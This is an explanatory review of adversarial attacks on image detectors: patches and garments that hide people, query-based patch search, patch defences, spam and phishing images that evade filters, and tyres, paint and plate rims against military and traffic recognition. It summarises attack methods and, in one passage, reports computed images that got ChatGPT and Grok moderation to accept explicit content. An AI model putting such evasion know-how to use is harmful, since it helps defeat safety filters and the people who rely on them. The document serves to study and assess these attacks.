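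AP can also fall when the detector still finds people. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* points out that a patch can split the box around a person into several smaller ones, or shrink it to the upper body. These boxes may overlap the true one too little to count as correct, which lowers AP, but a car would still brake for the "smaller" pedestrian. The paper therefore counts an attack as successful only if no box touches the person. One of its patches cut YOLOv3's AP to 16.5%, but by this stricter measure it hid someone in only 50.2% of pictures.

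By the same measure, the 2019 patch hid people from YOLOv2 in 21.9% of pictures, and a patch of random noise did so in 16.4%. Most of the pictures came from driving datasets, in which people look small, so this was a hard test for a patch designed on closer views. The random-noise result also shows why a study needs a control patch, because covering part of someone's body with anything sometimes hides them.

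### From a cardboard square to a whole garment

A piece of cardboard held in front of the chest is conspicuous. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) tried posters and clothes instead. They computed patterns that lower the object score, some for a single detector and some for several, and tested each pattern on detectors they had not used to design it.

Clothes bend a printed pattern, so *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) modelled the curve of the body, wrinkles, the viewing angle and partial obstruction. Its clothes hid the wearer from YOLOv2 with a success rate of 86.56% in digital tests. With real clothes, the rate reached 100% when the wearer stood still and 77% when they moved. The 100% is a best case and does not show that the clothes worked better on a body than on a screen. The 77% is more informative, because people passing a surveillance camera are usually moving.

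A chest patch also can't hide the wearer from a camera behind them, so later designs covered the whole garment. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such textures. AdvTexture (2022) repeats across the fabric, so part of the pattern faces the camera from any side. AdvCaT (2023) resembles ordinary camouflage. Li and colleagues rendered a figure wearing each outfit into photographs of different scenes and ran Faster R-CNN on them. AP was 86.4% without an adversarial outfit, 0.2% with AdvTexture and 0.3% with AdvCaT.

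These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the detector's internals and never had to print anything. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) made the task harder. They put 13 published person-hiding patterns on figures in a driving simulator and ran 48 detectors on the images, varying the weather, distance and camera angle. They tested each attack on 7,200 images. Most of the attacks reduced the share of people detected by less than 20%. AdvTexture did best, but much less well than in the test by Li and colleagues.

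Lian and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the original papers' because many of the 48 detectors are newer and more robust than those the attackers had designed for, and because the viewing conditions were more varied. Both reasons would also apply to someone who wears such a garment in the street without knowing which detector the camera uses.

Making a pattern look natural tends to weaken it even more. In one comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the detectors' AP was 33.9% with the 2019 patch, but 73.5% and 71.2% with two patches that image generators had made to look like ordinary pictures.

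### Distance, light and movement

Zheng and colleagues made some of the most systematic measurements of printed patches in front of a real camera. They printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 frames with a phone, at five levels of light and from various distances and angles. The detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 metres, so the patches had lost much of their effect by 9 metres. The paper lists tests only at 3, 6 and 9 metres, so the 60% probably comes from the 3-metre test. Brighter light also weakened the patches. Eighteen frames per patch are too few to rank the patches, and the test did not include clothes.

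*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024), a study from Graz University of Technology, offers an explanation for the effect of light. The researchers set up a few objects indoors, including a bottle, a tennis racket and a picture of a person, and changed the lighting with a coloured lamp. Once the image became overexposed, the patch stopped working and the detector detected objects as well as it had without the patch. Overexposure turns the brightest areas the same white, which erases the patch's pattern. Dimmer light made little difference.

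When Schack and colleagues brightened the picture in software instead, the patch kept working, so an attacker who had tested it only on a computer would have missed the problem. The patch also worked better under simulated coloured light than under real coloured light. Under one colour, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 with the real lamp and 0.14 with the closest digital imitation. These tests used a patch that lies beside the objects. A second patch, which covers part of its target, cut the detector's average confidence in the pictured person from 0.70 to 0.19, but turning the patch 60 degrees to either side brought the confidence back to about 0.6.

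The Graz team kept the camera's exposure fixed, and a camera with automatic exposure would overexpose less often. They also did not test outdoors, where the sun, the weather and the wearer's movement would all vary at once.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* describes an outdoor test with a moving car. The researchers attached an A4 print to the chest of a person standing still and facing the car, then filmed with a phone from inside the car as it approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. When the person held a blank sheet, the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, found them reliably, with a confidence above 0.9. With the new patch, it missed them for 2.3 seconds without a break, over roughly the last 4 metres. Three older patches, including the 2019 one, never hid the person for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

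At 30 km/h a car covers 4 metres in about half a second. A car that had detected the person from farther away would have started braking before the patch took effect. The researchers focused on short range because they thought a failure there would be most dangerous. They ran a small research detector on phone video instead of testing a car's own system.

The newest patches are meant to work on detectors that the attacker has not seen. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriPatch, which simultaneously attacks the confidence scores, the positions of the boxes, and non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicates. The reasoning is that if a patch disrupts only one of these, the others can compensate. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, TriPatch reduced AP to between 0.9% and 28.4% on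 the detectors it was designed for. AP was below 45% on other detectors.

In the same comparison, the 2019 method left AP between 5.7% and 39.4%, so seven years of work have brought a moderate gain. The 5.7% is for YOLOv2. The original patch left 25.5% on the same detector, which shows how much such figures depend on the set-up. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) describes the weakest of the five older methods, which uses several patches for different parts of the body, including the face, arms and legs. This method left AP between 48.6% and 64.2%.

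Yan and colleagues also had volunteers wear a 24-centimetre print of TriPatch, and report high success rates in 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. But the greatest distance was 1.5 metres, and the volunteers never turned more than 30 degrees from the camera. Many surveillance cameras film people from farther away and from above.

### Finding a patch by trial and error

All of these patches come from attackers who had some detector's internals to work with. MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed a black-box attack, PatchBandit, that needs only the boxes and confidence scores a detector returns for each picture. It works in rounds:

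1. The program picks a place in the picture where a patch seems likely to help, based on the results so far.
2. It makes several slightly different versions of the patch at random, submits a picture with each, and records the detector's confidence in the target object.
3. It changes the patch in the direction of the versions that lowered the confidence most.
4. If several rounds bring no progress, it enlarges the patch.

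An attack counted as a success if it lowered the detector's confidence by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. Attacks succeeded on 77.5% of pictures with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median number of queries was 1,079 for YOLOv5, 177 for Faster R-CNN and 290 for YOLOS. Elsewhere, the paper gives 49 for YOLOv5 and 8 for Faster R-CNN. Both figures are about 22 times lower, so they may be counts of rounds rather than single queries.

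MohajerAnsari and colleagues compare this with a 2023 method that used about 110,000 queries, but that method produces one patch for use in many pictures, while PatchBandit computes a new patch for each picture. Someone walking past a camera needs a patch that works in many pictures, because every frame is a new picture. PatchBandit's targets were also objects of any class, and its only printed test used bottles about half a metre away. In one of the four results from that test, the detector still reported a bottle with a confidence of 0.81, though in the wrong place.

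A surveillance camera would not give the attacker the feedback this search needs, because a passer-by can't see the detector's boxes or scores. At best they find out later whether a guard came, and a guard may come or stay away for other reasons. Each query would take a new print and another walk past the camera, and a thousand walks would attract attention. An attacker who bought the same camera and could read its output could do the search at home. Without knowing the model, they would have to design the patch on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers.

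### Removing patches and training detectors to ignore them

Some defences look for a patch in the picture, blank it out and pass the rest to the detector. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences, most of which remove or suppress the patch, against 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision for people averaged 30.7%. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5%. PAD reached 76.1% but took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video. With printed patches, PAD did worse than many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches.

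Removing patches is also less reliable when people are small in the picture. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* reports that NAPGuard, a program that locates patches, had an average precision of 99.5% on ordinary photographs of pedestrians but only 43% to 58% on four driving datasets.

An attacker who knows which defence is in use can design a patch to get past it. For example, a defence called LGS smooths areas where the colours change abruptly, so the attacker penalises abrupt changes when computing the patch, which makes it smoother. Other defences are harder to avoid. Jedi looks for areas with an unusually high density of information, and Zheng and colleagues found that a patch without this property is less effective.

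Li and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker knows both the detector and the defence. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for people with no patch, with a patch made by the 2019 method, and with the two full-garment textures.

| Defence | No patch | 2019 method | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
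| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The detector performed worse against the patch with LGS than with no defence. Against the full-garment textures, none of the defences that leave the detector's training unchanged kept AP above 6%.

PBCAT, Li and colleagues' method, is a form of adversarial training. While the detector learns, the software repeatedly computes new patches and places them on objects in the training pictures. The labels stay correct, so the detector learns to find the objects despite the patches. The software also adds faint noise, computed in the same way, to the whole picture. The noise helps against clothing, which covers far more of the body than a patch does. A detector trained on patches alone reached an AP of only 1.6% against AdvTexture.

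The benefit varies with the detector's design. With PBCAT, the transformer-based detector DN-DETR reached only 16.8% against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues also tested real clothes, using four videos of people in adversarial outfits. Faster R-CNN often missed these people after ordinary training and found them in most frames after PBCAT, but the paper gives no figures.

Defenders have an advantage over time because they can update their software, while the pattern on a garment stays the same. Zheng and colleagues retrained a patch-removal program called SAC on a larger collection of patches and tested it on a clothing pattern by Wu and colleagues that was not in the collection. The detector's average precision rose from 4.2% to 71.3%.

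### Clothing sold as protection from cameras

Some companies sell patterned clothes to people who object to surveillance. The Italian label Cap_able, for example, says its knitwear makes YOLO mistake the wearer for an animal. There appears to be no published independent test of this or any similar product, and no documented case of someone using one to escape detection. The lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a successful wearer would not set off an alert for anyone to investigate.

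The laboratory results give buyers little reason to be confident that the clothing works. Shops and police forces don't announce which detectors they use, and most published patterns did poorly on detectors other than those they were designed for. The wearer also has to stay hidden the whole time they are in view, because a single detection can raise an alert. A convincing test would involve filming people walking in the garment at realistic distances, running several current detectors on the video, and comparing the results with those for an ordinary patterned jumper of the same cut.

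Even a garment that passed such a test might not protect the wearer's identity, because face recognition systems usually find faces with a separate detector and a jumper leaves the face uncovered.

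## How spammers and phishers evade image detectors

The clearest measured use of adversarial attacks in the real world is by spammers. Researchers have collected thousands of images that spammers altered to get past automated filters. These filters detect explicit pictures on social media, or phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. They do not detect people or road signs in street scenes, and there is no documented case of someone evading a camera by wearing a patterned jumper.

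The evidence is still relevant to street-scene detectors because the filters use similar neural networks. Some phishing filters even use an object detector, Faster R-CNN, to find the logo on a page. Spammers also have an easier task than someone trying to fool a detector with a printed sign. Their image reaches the filter much as they made it, without passing through a camera or being affected by distance or weather. They can see whether a post stays up, and they lose little if an attempt fails. If criminals used computed patterns anywhere, spam and phishing would be likely places to find them.

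### Altered advertisements on two Chinese platforms

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for pornographic advertising images that evade filters. In the spring and summer of 2018 they collected 4,042,698 images from popular pages on Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, both of which ban explicit pictures. The advertisements they found mostly promoted pornographic websites, videos and apps.

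Existing filters were no use for finding images that people had made to defeat them, so the team built a tool called Malèna. They reasoned that an advertiser has to leave the contact details legible and some of the explicit content recognisable, or the advertisement won't attract anyone. The tool works in four steps:

1. It looks for text or a QR code, and drops images that have neither.
2. An object detector, Mask R-CNN, draws a box around each person and marks which pixels in the box belong to them.
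3. A classifier checks each person separately for explicit content, which reduces the effect of noise or stickers elsewhere in the picture.
4. The tool runs the remaining images through four existing filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and the company Clarifai, and keeps those that at least one filter misses.

Malèna reported 4,353 images, or about 1 in 930. The rate was about 1 in 1,100 on Tieba and 1 in 240 in Weibo comments. Of these images, 35.6% passed all four filters.

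People could easily see the changes. About 49% of the images had added noise, 35% had something covering part of the body, 25% were at an angle and 19% were blurred. Colour changes, such as conversion to greyscale, appeared in 4%. When the team applied five kinds of these changes to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, the filters from Google and Yahoo became much less reliable. Advertisers also disguised their contact details. The open-source scanner ZBar failed on 595 of the 1,430 QR codes, all of which still worked in the WeChat app.

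The 4,353 images came from far fewer advertisers. The largest campaign spread 1,325 images through 1,314 accounts in three months, and 1,238 of the images were variants of a single picture. The three largest campaigns produced more than half of all the images. Some images also appeared many times, including one that 251 accounts posted 4,171 times.

Some advertisers who got past a filter later lost their accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

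### How far to trust the count

Malèna's last step discarded any altered image that all four filters caught, so 35.6% is the share that passed all four among images that at least one filter missed, not among all the spammers' attempts. Had there been another 4,353 altered images that every filter caught, the share that passed all four would have been 17.8%. The individual filters' detection rates, which ranged from 28.5% to 39.7%, are too low for the same reason. Images that the platforms blocked before publication are also missing from the data.

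The rule can also let in images that nobody altered, because an ordinary explicit advertisement counts if one filter misses it. This seems to have happened, based on the paper's counts. The team recorded 5,897 uses of seven techniques, and 816 images had at least three each. That leaves at most 3,449 uses for the other 3,537 images, so at least 88 images had no recorded technique.

Yuan and colleagues tested Malèna on 250 evasive images and 250 others, all labelled by hand. It found 212 of the evasive images, a recall of 85%, and most of its misses came from failing to detect the text on the image. It also wrongly flagged 21 of the other images, so its precision was 91%. If both rates held for the whole collection, the true number of evasive images would be 4,353 × 0.91 / 0.85, or about 4,660.

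The tool's recall on the test images may carry over to the collection, but its precision can't, because half of the test images were evasive, compared with roughly one in a thousand in the collection. The tool wrongly reported 21 of the 250 harmless test images. At that rate it would have made about 340,000 false reports among the collection's four million images, but it made only 4,353 reports in all. The harmless test images must therefore have been much harder to classify than typical ones. Yuan and colleagues describe more than 4,000 of the reported images as confirmed, and sorting them by technique would have exposed many errors, but they don't explain how they did the confirming.

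The figure of 1 in 930 is therefore a rough estimate for popular pages on two platforms in 2018. In a smaller check of Twitter, the team found 6 such images among 80,000, or about 1 in 13,000. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. Advertisers on Twitter also avoid moderation in other ways. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (2024) describes a post whose text is a harmless English sentence but whose username and images advertise forged certificates.

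### The same changes against newer filters

There appears to be no comparable count from a social media platform since 2019, but researchers have tested whether the old methods still work. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) submitted 1,000 pornographic images to commercial filters from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, then submitted altered versions. They counted an attack as successful if the filter flagged the original but not the altered version.

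| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Inverted colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Noise, with a similarity score of at least 0.6 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

Greyscale had little effect, but noise still got almost a third or more of the images past each service. The similarity score compares the structure of two images and is 1 if they are identical. It does not measure whether an altered picture would still appeal to an advertiser's audience, and the team did not ask people whether it would. The team tested filters that websites can rent, but a platform may combine such a filter with other checks, so the figures do not show how many altered images reach users.

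### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Phishers have a similar problem to advertisers, since their page has to look like a well-known brand to a person but not to a filter. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one security company, called Sigma in the paper, compares pages with the sites of known brands. Sigma treats a page as phishing if its software is highly confident that the page imitates a brand, and as harmless if the confidence is low. Pages in between go to human analysts.

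Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a commercial detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for decades. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, cite company names in a different style and stretched logos as examples from that work.

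Phishing pages with visible changes can still fool people. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of pages from Sigma's middle group, most of them poorly made, and showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most participants recognised the crude pages as suspicious, but the best pages fooled nearly everyone, including people with expertise in computing.

Apruzzese and colleagues' other two case studies suggest why an attacker might not bother with computation. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the top ones block bulk activity, including the repeated queries that a black-box attack needs. Deep learning is mostly useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't tell which change to a picture affected the result. A search like PatchBandit's would fail because it needs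 a confidence score after every query.

In the remaining case, a public contest in 2021, participants altered phishing pages to evade black-box detectors. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. The contest gave them direct feedback, which Facebook's system withholds, but both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and didn't need an optimisation algorithm.

### A larger collection of phishing pages

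Ji and colleagues assembled a much larger sample of 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands. The addresses came from reports to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. The team gave six detectors from published research the same information about brands, then ran each detector on all the pages. They measured false alarms on 2,500 snapshots of legitimate websites.

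| Detector | Phishing pages detected | Legitimate pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 52.7% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 30.3% | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | 86.3% | 93.9% |

PhishZoo's high detection rate means little because the tool flags almost everything. The other detectors missed between 30% and 70% of real phishing pages, but some of those misses were not the result of an attack, because the pages imitated brands that the detectors had no information about.

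To find out why the detectors missed some phishing pages, the team examined 6,000 of them, 1,000 for each detector. With Phishpedia, which recognises logos, 19.4% of the misses involved an outdated logo, 15.7% a changed logo background, 8.8% a removed logo and 5.8% a change of colour. The paper calls all of these evasion strategies, but a screenshot doesn't show whether the phisher meant to evade detection. A phisher who removes a logo may be trying to evade a filter, while one who uses an outdated logo may just have copied an old template.

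In 206 of Phishpedia's misses, the logo looked right and the software located it correctly, but its similarity to the genuine logo was too low. In 190 of these cases the similarity was between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers might be keeping logos convincing to people while staying under the threshold. The scores are weak evidence that attackers do this deliberately, because every miss of this kind falls below the threshold by definition, and an innocently resized or compressed logo could also score 0.7. The team did not compare the scores with those of harmless copies.

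In a further experiment, crude changes to logos evaded Phishpedia far more often than computed noise did. The team placed altered logos on copies of real pages and gave the pages misspelled web addresses. Phishpedia detected 67.7% of the pages with the original logos and 58.3% of those with faint noise computed by projected gradient descent. Its detection rate fell to 17.9% when the team changed the colours and 11.4% when they removed the logos. The noise was a transfer attack, computed against a different model, so a phisher who had the target detector might do better with it.

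### Would anyone notice an optimised attack?

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is stronger than the paper's argument. In the conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and on their poster they called for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples. The claim also covers only attacks that use gradients. Adding visible noise to a picture so that a filter misses it is an adversarial attack, whether or not anyone computed the noise.

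Researchers can count a subtle, optimised attack only if it is in their sample, they examine it and they recognise it. The 9,000 phishing pages that the detector was uncertain about are unlikely to include such attacks. An attacker who could compute the detector's confidence would push it low enough for the software to treat the page as harmless, and analysts would never see the page. The sample therefore consists of pages that only partly fooled the detector, so one would expect to find crude tricks in it.

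Ji and colleagues' collection is better in this respect because it came from reports rather than one detector's low-confidence results. It would still omit any page that nobody reported. Faint computed noise on a small logo can also be hard to recognize because it can look like the effect of image compression.

In the most direct search, Yuan and colleagues looked through their images for good-quality pictures with almost imperceptible changes that all four filters had missed, and found none. To test whether Malèna could have found such pictures, they computed 200 of them against Yahoo's filter, which missed all 200. Malèna detected 196, so an inability to detect such pictures is unlikely to explain why the search found none.

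However, the search required an image to pass all four filters. An image optimised against one filter often fails on others, as the transfer results for stop signs and clothing showed. A spammer on Tieba would mainly have needed to fool Baidu's filter, and the search would have missed a picture that fooled only that one. The 200 test pictures also came from a single method aimed at a filter whose internals are public. The search still makes it unlikely that optimised images were widely used on these platforms in 2018, but it could have missed a few skilled spammers.

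Optimised attacks can work against current commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking judged explicit images suitable for social media after the researchers made computed changes to them. They also attacked a filter in the chatbot Grok that is stricter with pictures of women than of men, and Grok accepted 81% of requests with altered AI-generated pictures of women. Such attacks may be less dependable than published success rates suggest. Wu et al. (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, tested black-box attacks directly on cloud services and found them less effective than earlier papers had reported.

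*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, in this case to evade software that detects network intrusions. It bases this on the work of Apruzzese and colleagues rather than on a new search for evidence.

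## Attempts to hide aircraft and number plates from automated recognition

Armies that want to protect their lorries from drones, and drivers who don't want police cameras to record every journey, have tried to defeat automated recognition. They have mostly used methods such as car tyres, white paint and vandalism, which are cruder than the patterns in research papers. They have less room to experiment than spammers, who can send out hundreds of variants of a picture and lose little when a filter catches one.

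### Tyres on Russian bombers

A satellite picture from 28 August 2023 shows car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles (480 km) from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base several times. Cotovio and Mezzofiore of CNN could not establish why the tyres were there (*Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*), but experts told them that the tyres might shield the aircraft from drones or make them harder to see, especially at night.

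The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) suggests instead that tyres might change an aircraft's appearance enough to stop a missile from recognising it. Some missiles take pictures as they near the target and compare them with stored images. Ukraine had recently received one such missile, the Storm Shadow, which uses infrared pictures.

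The article presents a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. Moore said that if someone puts tyres on top of a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a classic example and used it to argue that soldiers need to be able to retrain recognition software quickly. In the published quotations, she did not say why Russia used tyres, which models had failed or how often. Business Insider reported the same remarks more cautiously, as a description of what the tactic can do.

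Moore's remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some computer vision models, but Russia's purpose remains conjecture. The tyres may have had several uses. According to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, they also make aircraft harder to see in satellite radar images.

Russia kept using the tyres for at least a year. DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at the Olenya base in the Arctic in October 2024. This suggests that commanders thought the tyres were worth their small cost. It doesn't show that the tyres worked, and there appears to be no public comparison of attacks on covered and uncovered aircraft.

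Russian forces have also painted bomber silhouettes on the tarmac at Engels-2, presumably to mislead weapons or analysts. This resembles an appearing attack. Crude decoys may not fool modern software for long. General David Allvin, then US Air Force chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough and that a convincing decoy would also have to imitate a real aircraft's signals and routine.

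### Striped lorries in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of army lorries with white patterns over their dark green paint. The War Zone identified Ural and KamAZ lorries and at least two designs, one with roughly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The patterns covered most of each vehicle, including the wheels.

The purpose of the paint is clearer than that of the tyres. The bloggers said it was meant to confuse drones that use AI, and one named the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply convoys. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a copy of a France 24 report, quotes James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, as saying the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting".

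In the First World War, the British artist Norman Wilkinson developed "dazzle" patterns for ships, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading. Similar paint would work differently against a detector. A model trained only on pictures of plain green lorries may give a striped one a low score. The painter needs to know only that the model's training pictures probably didn't include striped lorries.

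That advantage disappears once the training pictures include painted vehicles. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, the engineer Todd Humphreys predicted a "brief shelf life" for any one paint job, although the classifier would first need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned in the France 24 report that a retrained system might link stripes to lorries too strongly and flag a civilian vehicle with a similar-looking logo.

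No public evidence shows that the stripes have saved a lorry. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said they would not hinder strikes at all, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures and has an interest in making the paint sound useless, but one of the Russian bloggers also thought it unlikely to affect modern drones.

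Even if the paint fools a detector, it may not protect the lorry. Ukrainian drones reportedly use thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones, and a thermal camera picks up an engine's heat whatever colour the lorry is painted. People also still fly the drones remotely, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). White stripes on dark green may even make the lorry easier for a pilot to spot. If the pilot has already chosen a lorry and the software only guides the final approach, the paint has to make the software lose its target during that approach.

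### Patterns on and around number plates

Drivers who object to number-plate readers have an easier target to study, because some plate-reading software is free to download. According to Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025), the software uses one model to find the plate in the picture, then character recognition to read the number. An attacker can try to disrupt either step.

The Hackaday article covers a September 2025 video by Benn Jordan, an American YouTuber who opposes the cameras. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* reports that his patterns made software such as YOLOv8 and OpenALPR misread or miss a plate that people could still read. It gives no success rates and describes no test on a camera in use.

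Jordan's published program, *PlateShapez*, adds random rectangles, ellipses, triangles and noise to pictures of cars and plates. It doesn't adjust the shapes to lower a plate reader's score, so it is simpler than the phrase "adversarial noise" in the news coverage suggests. Someone could run a reader on hundreds of the resulting pictures and keep the designs that it misreads, but this is much less efficient than following a gradient.

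The hobbyist project *scarecrow* uses gradients to design a frame that goes around the number plate. Its developer reports that 1,000 rounds of adjustment lowered the detector's confidence from 0.84 to 0.00 on the test plate supplied with the program. A result for one plate is weak evidence that a printed frame would work on a moving car.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested a similar idea with real prints. Their rim, called SPAR, is a poster that fits between the plate and the car and sticks out on all sides. They designed it as a white-box attack on fast-alpr, a free plate reader. In simplified notation, the software adjusted the rim's colours to minimise

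½ × (R − IoU / C) + 2.5 × V

IoU measures how closely the detector's box matches a box around the entire rim, and C is the detector's confidence that it has found a plate. Dividing by C rewards the attacker for lowering the detector's confidence. The program passes everything inside the detector's box to the character reader, so a box that includes the rim allows the rim to disrupt the reading as well. R is small when the character reader gives the false number the attacker wants. V is a smoothness penalty like the one Eykholt's group used for stop signs.

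The two researchers took 300 photographs of one car and used 240 of them to design the rim. AI coding assistants wrote all the code, and the attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing. In the best conditions, the rim reduced correct readings by 60%. A second version, meant to make the software report a specific false number, succeeded 18% of the time, although that number differed from the real one by only two characters.

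The 60% is a relative reduction, so a driver would not escape a network of cameras for long. If a camera reads 80% of plates correctly without the rim, it reads 32% with it. If a car passes five such cameras and their results are independent, there is about an 85% chance (1 − 0.68⁵) that at least one reads the plate. The chance is lower if the same light or angle causes several cameras to fail together.

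These results also depend on knowing the plate reader's internals. Most of the stop-sign patterns that Wang and colleagues tried on cars failed to transfer, and a driver trying to evade a commercial plate reader would face the same difficulty. Kalidasu and Ganapathy expected the rim to fail at night, when the plate reflects the camera's flash.

### What Texas law forbids

Laws against obscured plates predate adversarial patterns and may not cover every such pattern. Texas forbids coverings, attached stickers and illuminated devices that interfere with reading a plate. According to Kalidasu and Ganapathy, the law could make a patterned sticker on the plate illegal, and it prohibits an earlier attack by Zha and colleagues that projected spots of light onto the plate.

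The researchers argue that the SPAR rim is legal because it lies entirely outside the plate. They cite *United States v. Granado*, in which a court held that a plate frame is not one of the "insignia" that the law forbids. They also cite two rulings that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the text, which SPAR does not do. This is their own reading of the law, and the cases concern ordinary frames. A court might take a different view of a frame whose only purpose is to defeat a plate reader, and other states have different rules.

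A legal rim would still leave the rest of the car visible. The Decoder reports that systems such as those of Flock Safety, a large American supplier of plate readers, also record vehicle type, bumper stickers and damage.

### A wrapped car and a commercial camera

The best-documented attempt to fool a Flock camera used a pattern on the whole car. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes the work of Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who designs patterns for clothes and cars. According to Bitdefender, a security company, he spent a year and 31 million tests on a model that learns to generate these patterns by trial and error. In August 2026 he showed a Toyota Yaris wrapped in a pattern at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

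Carscoops (2026) describes a test that Swearingen's brand, noRecognition, ran with the motoring channel Donut Media. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to lower the score below that. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well.

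This product test shows that the camera failed at least once to recognise a wrapped car, but not how much the pattern contributed. Carscoops mentions no comparison with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, and a car without visible windows may be hard to recognise in any colour. The wrap also blocks the driver's view, which makes the method useless for driving, and anyone looking for the car would spot it immediately.

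People who want to stop the cameras have more direct methods, which work whatever detector a camera runs. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that some people damage them, which Flock's chief executive points out is a felony. Others have put pressure on local governments. DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras, counts at least 100 cities that have switched off their plate readers or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies.

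In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The protesters needed no knowledge of the cars' software. The tactic also does not depend on a recognition error, since stopping is a reasonable response to an unexpected object on the bonnet.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Whether these cases are adversarial attacks depends on the definition. A narrow definition requires the attacker to optimise the change, either by using a model's gradients or by searching for changes that lower the model's score. A broad definition includes any deliberate change to a machine-learning system's input meant to make it misrecognise something, even if the attacker only guessed what would work.

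Physical obstruction falls outside both. A plate reader makes no error when it reports no number for a plate covered by a board, because the number isn't in the picture.

| Case | Method | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | Camouflage or shield | No | Only if meant to fool machine learning |
| Bombers painted on tarmac | Decoy | No | Only if meant to fool machine learning |
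| Striped lorries | Camouflage | No, as far as is known | Yes |
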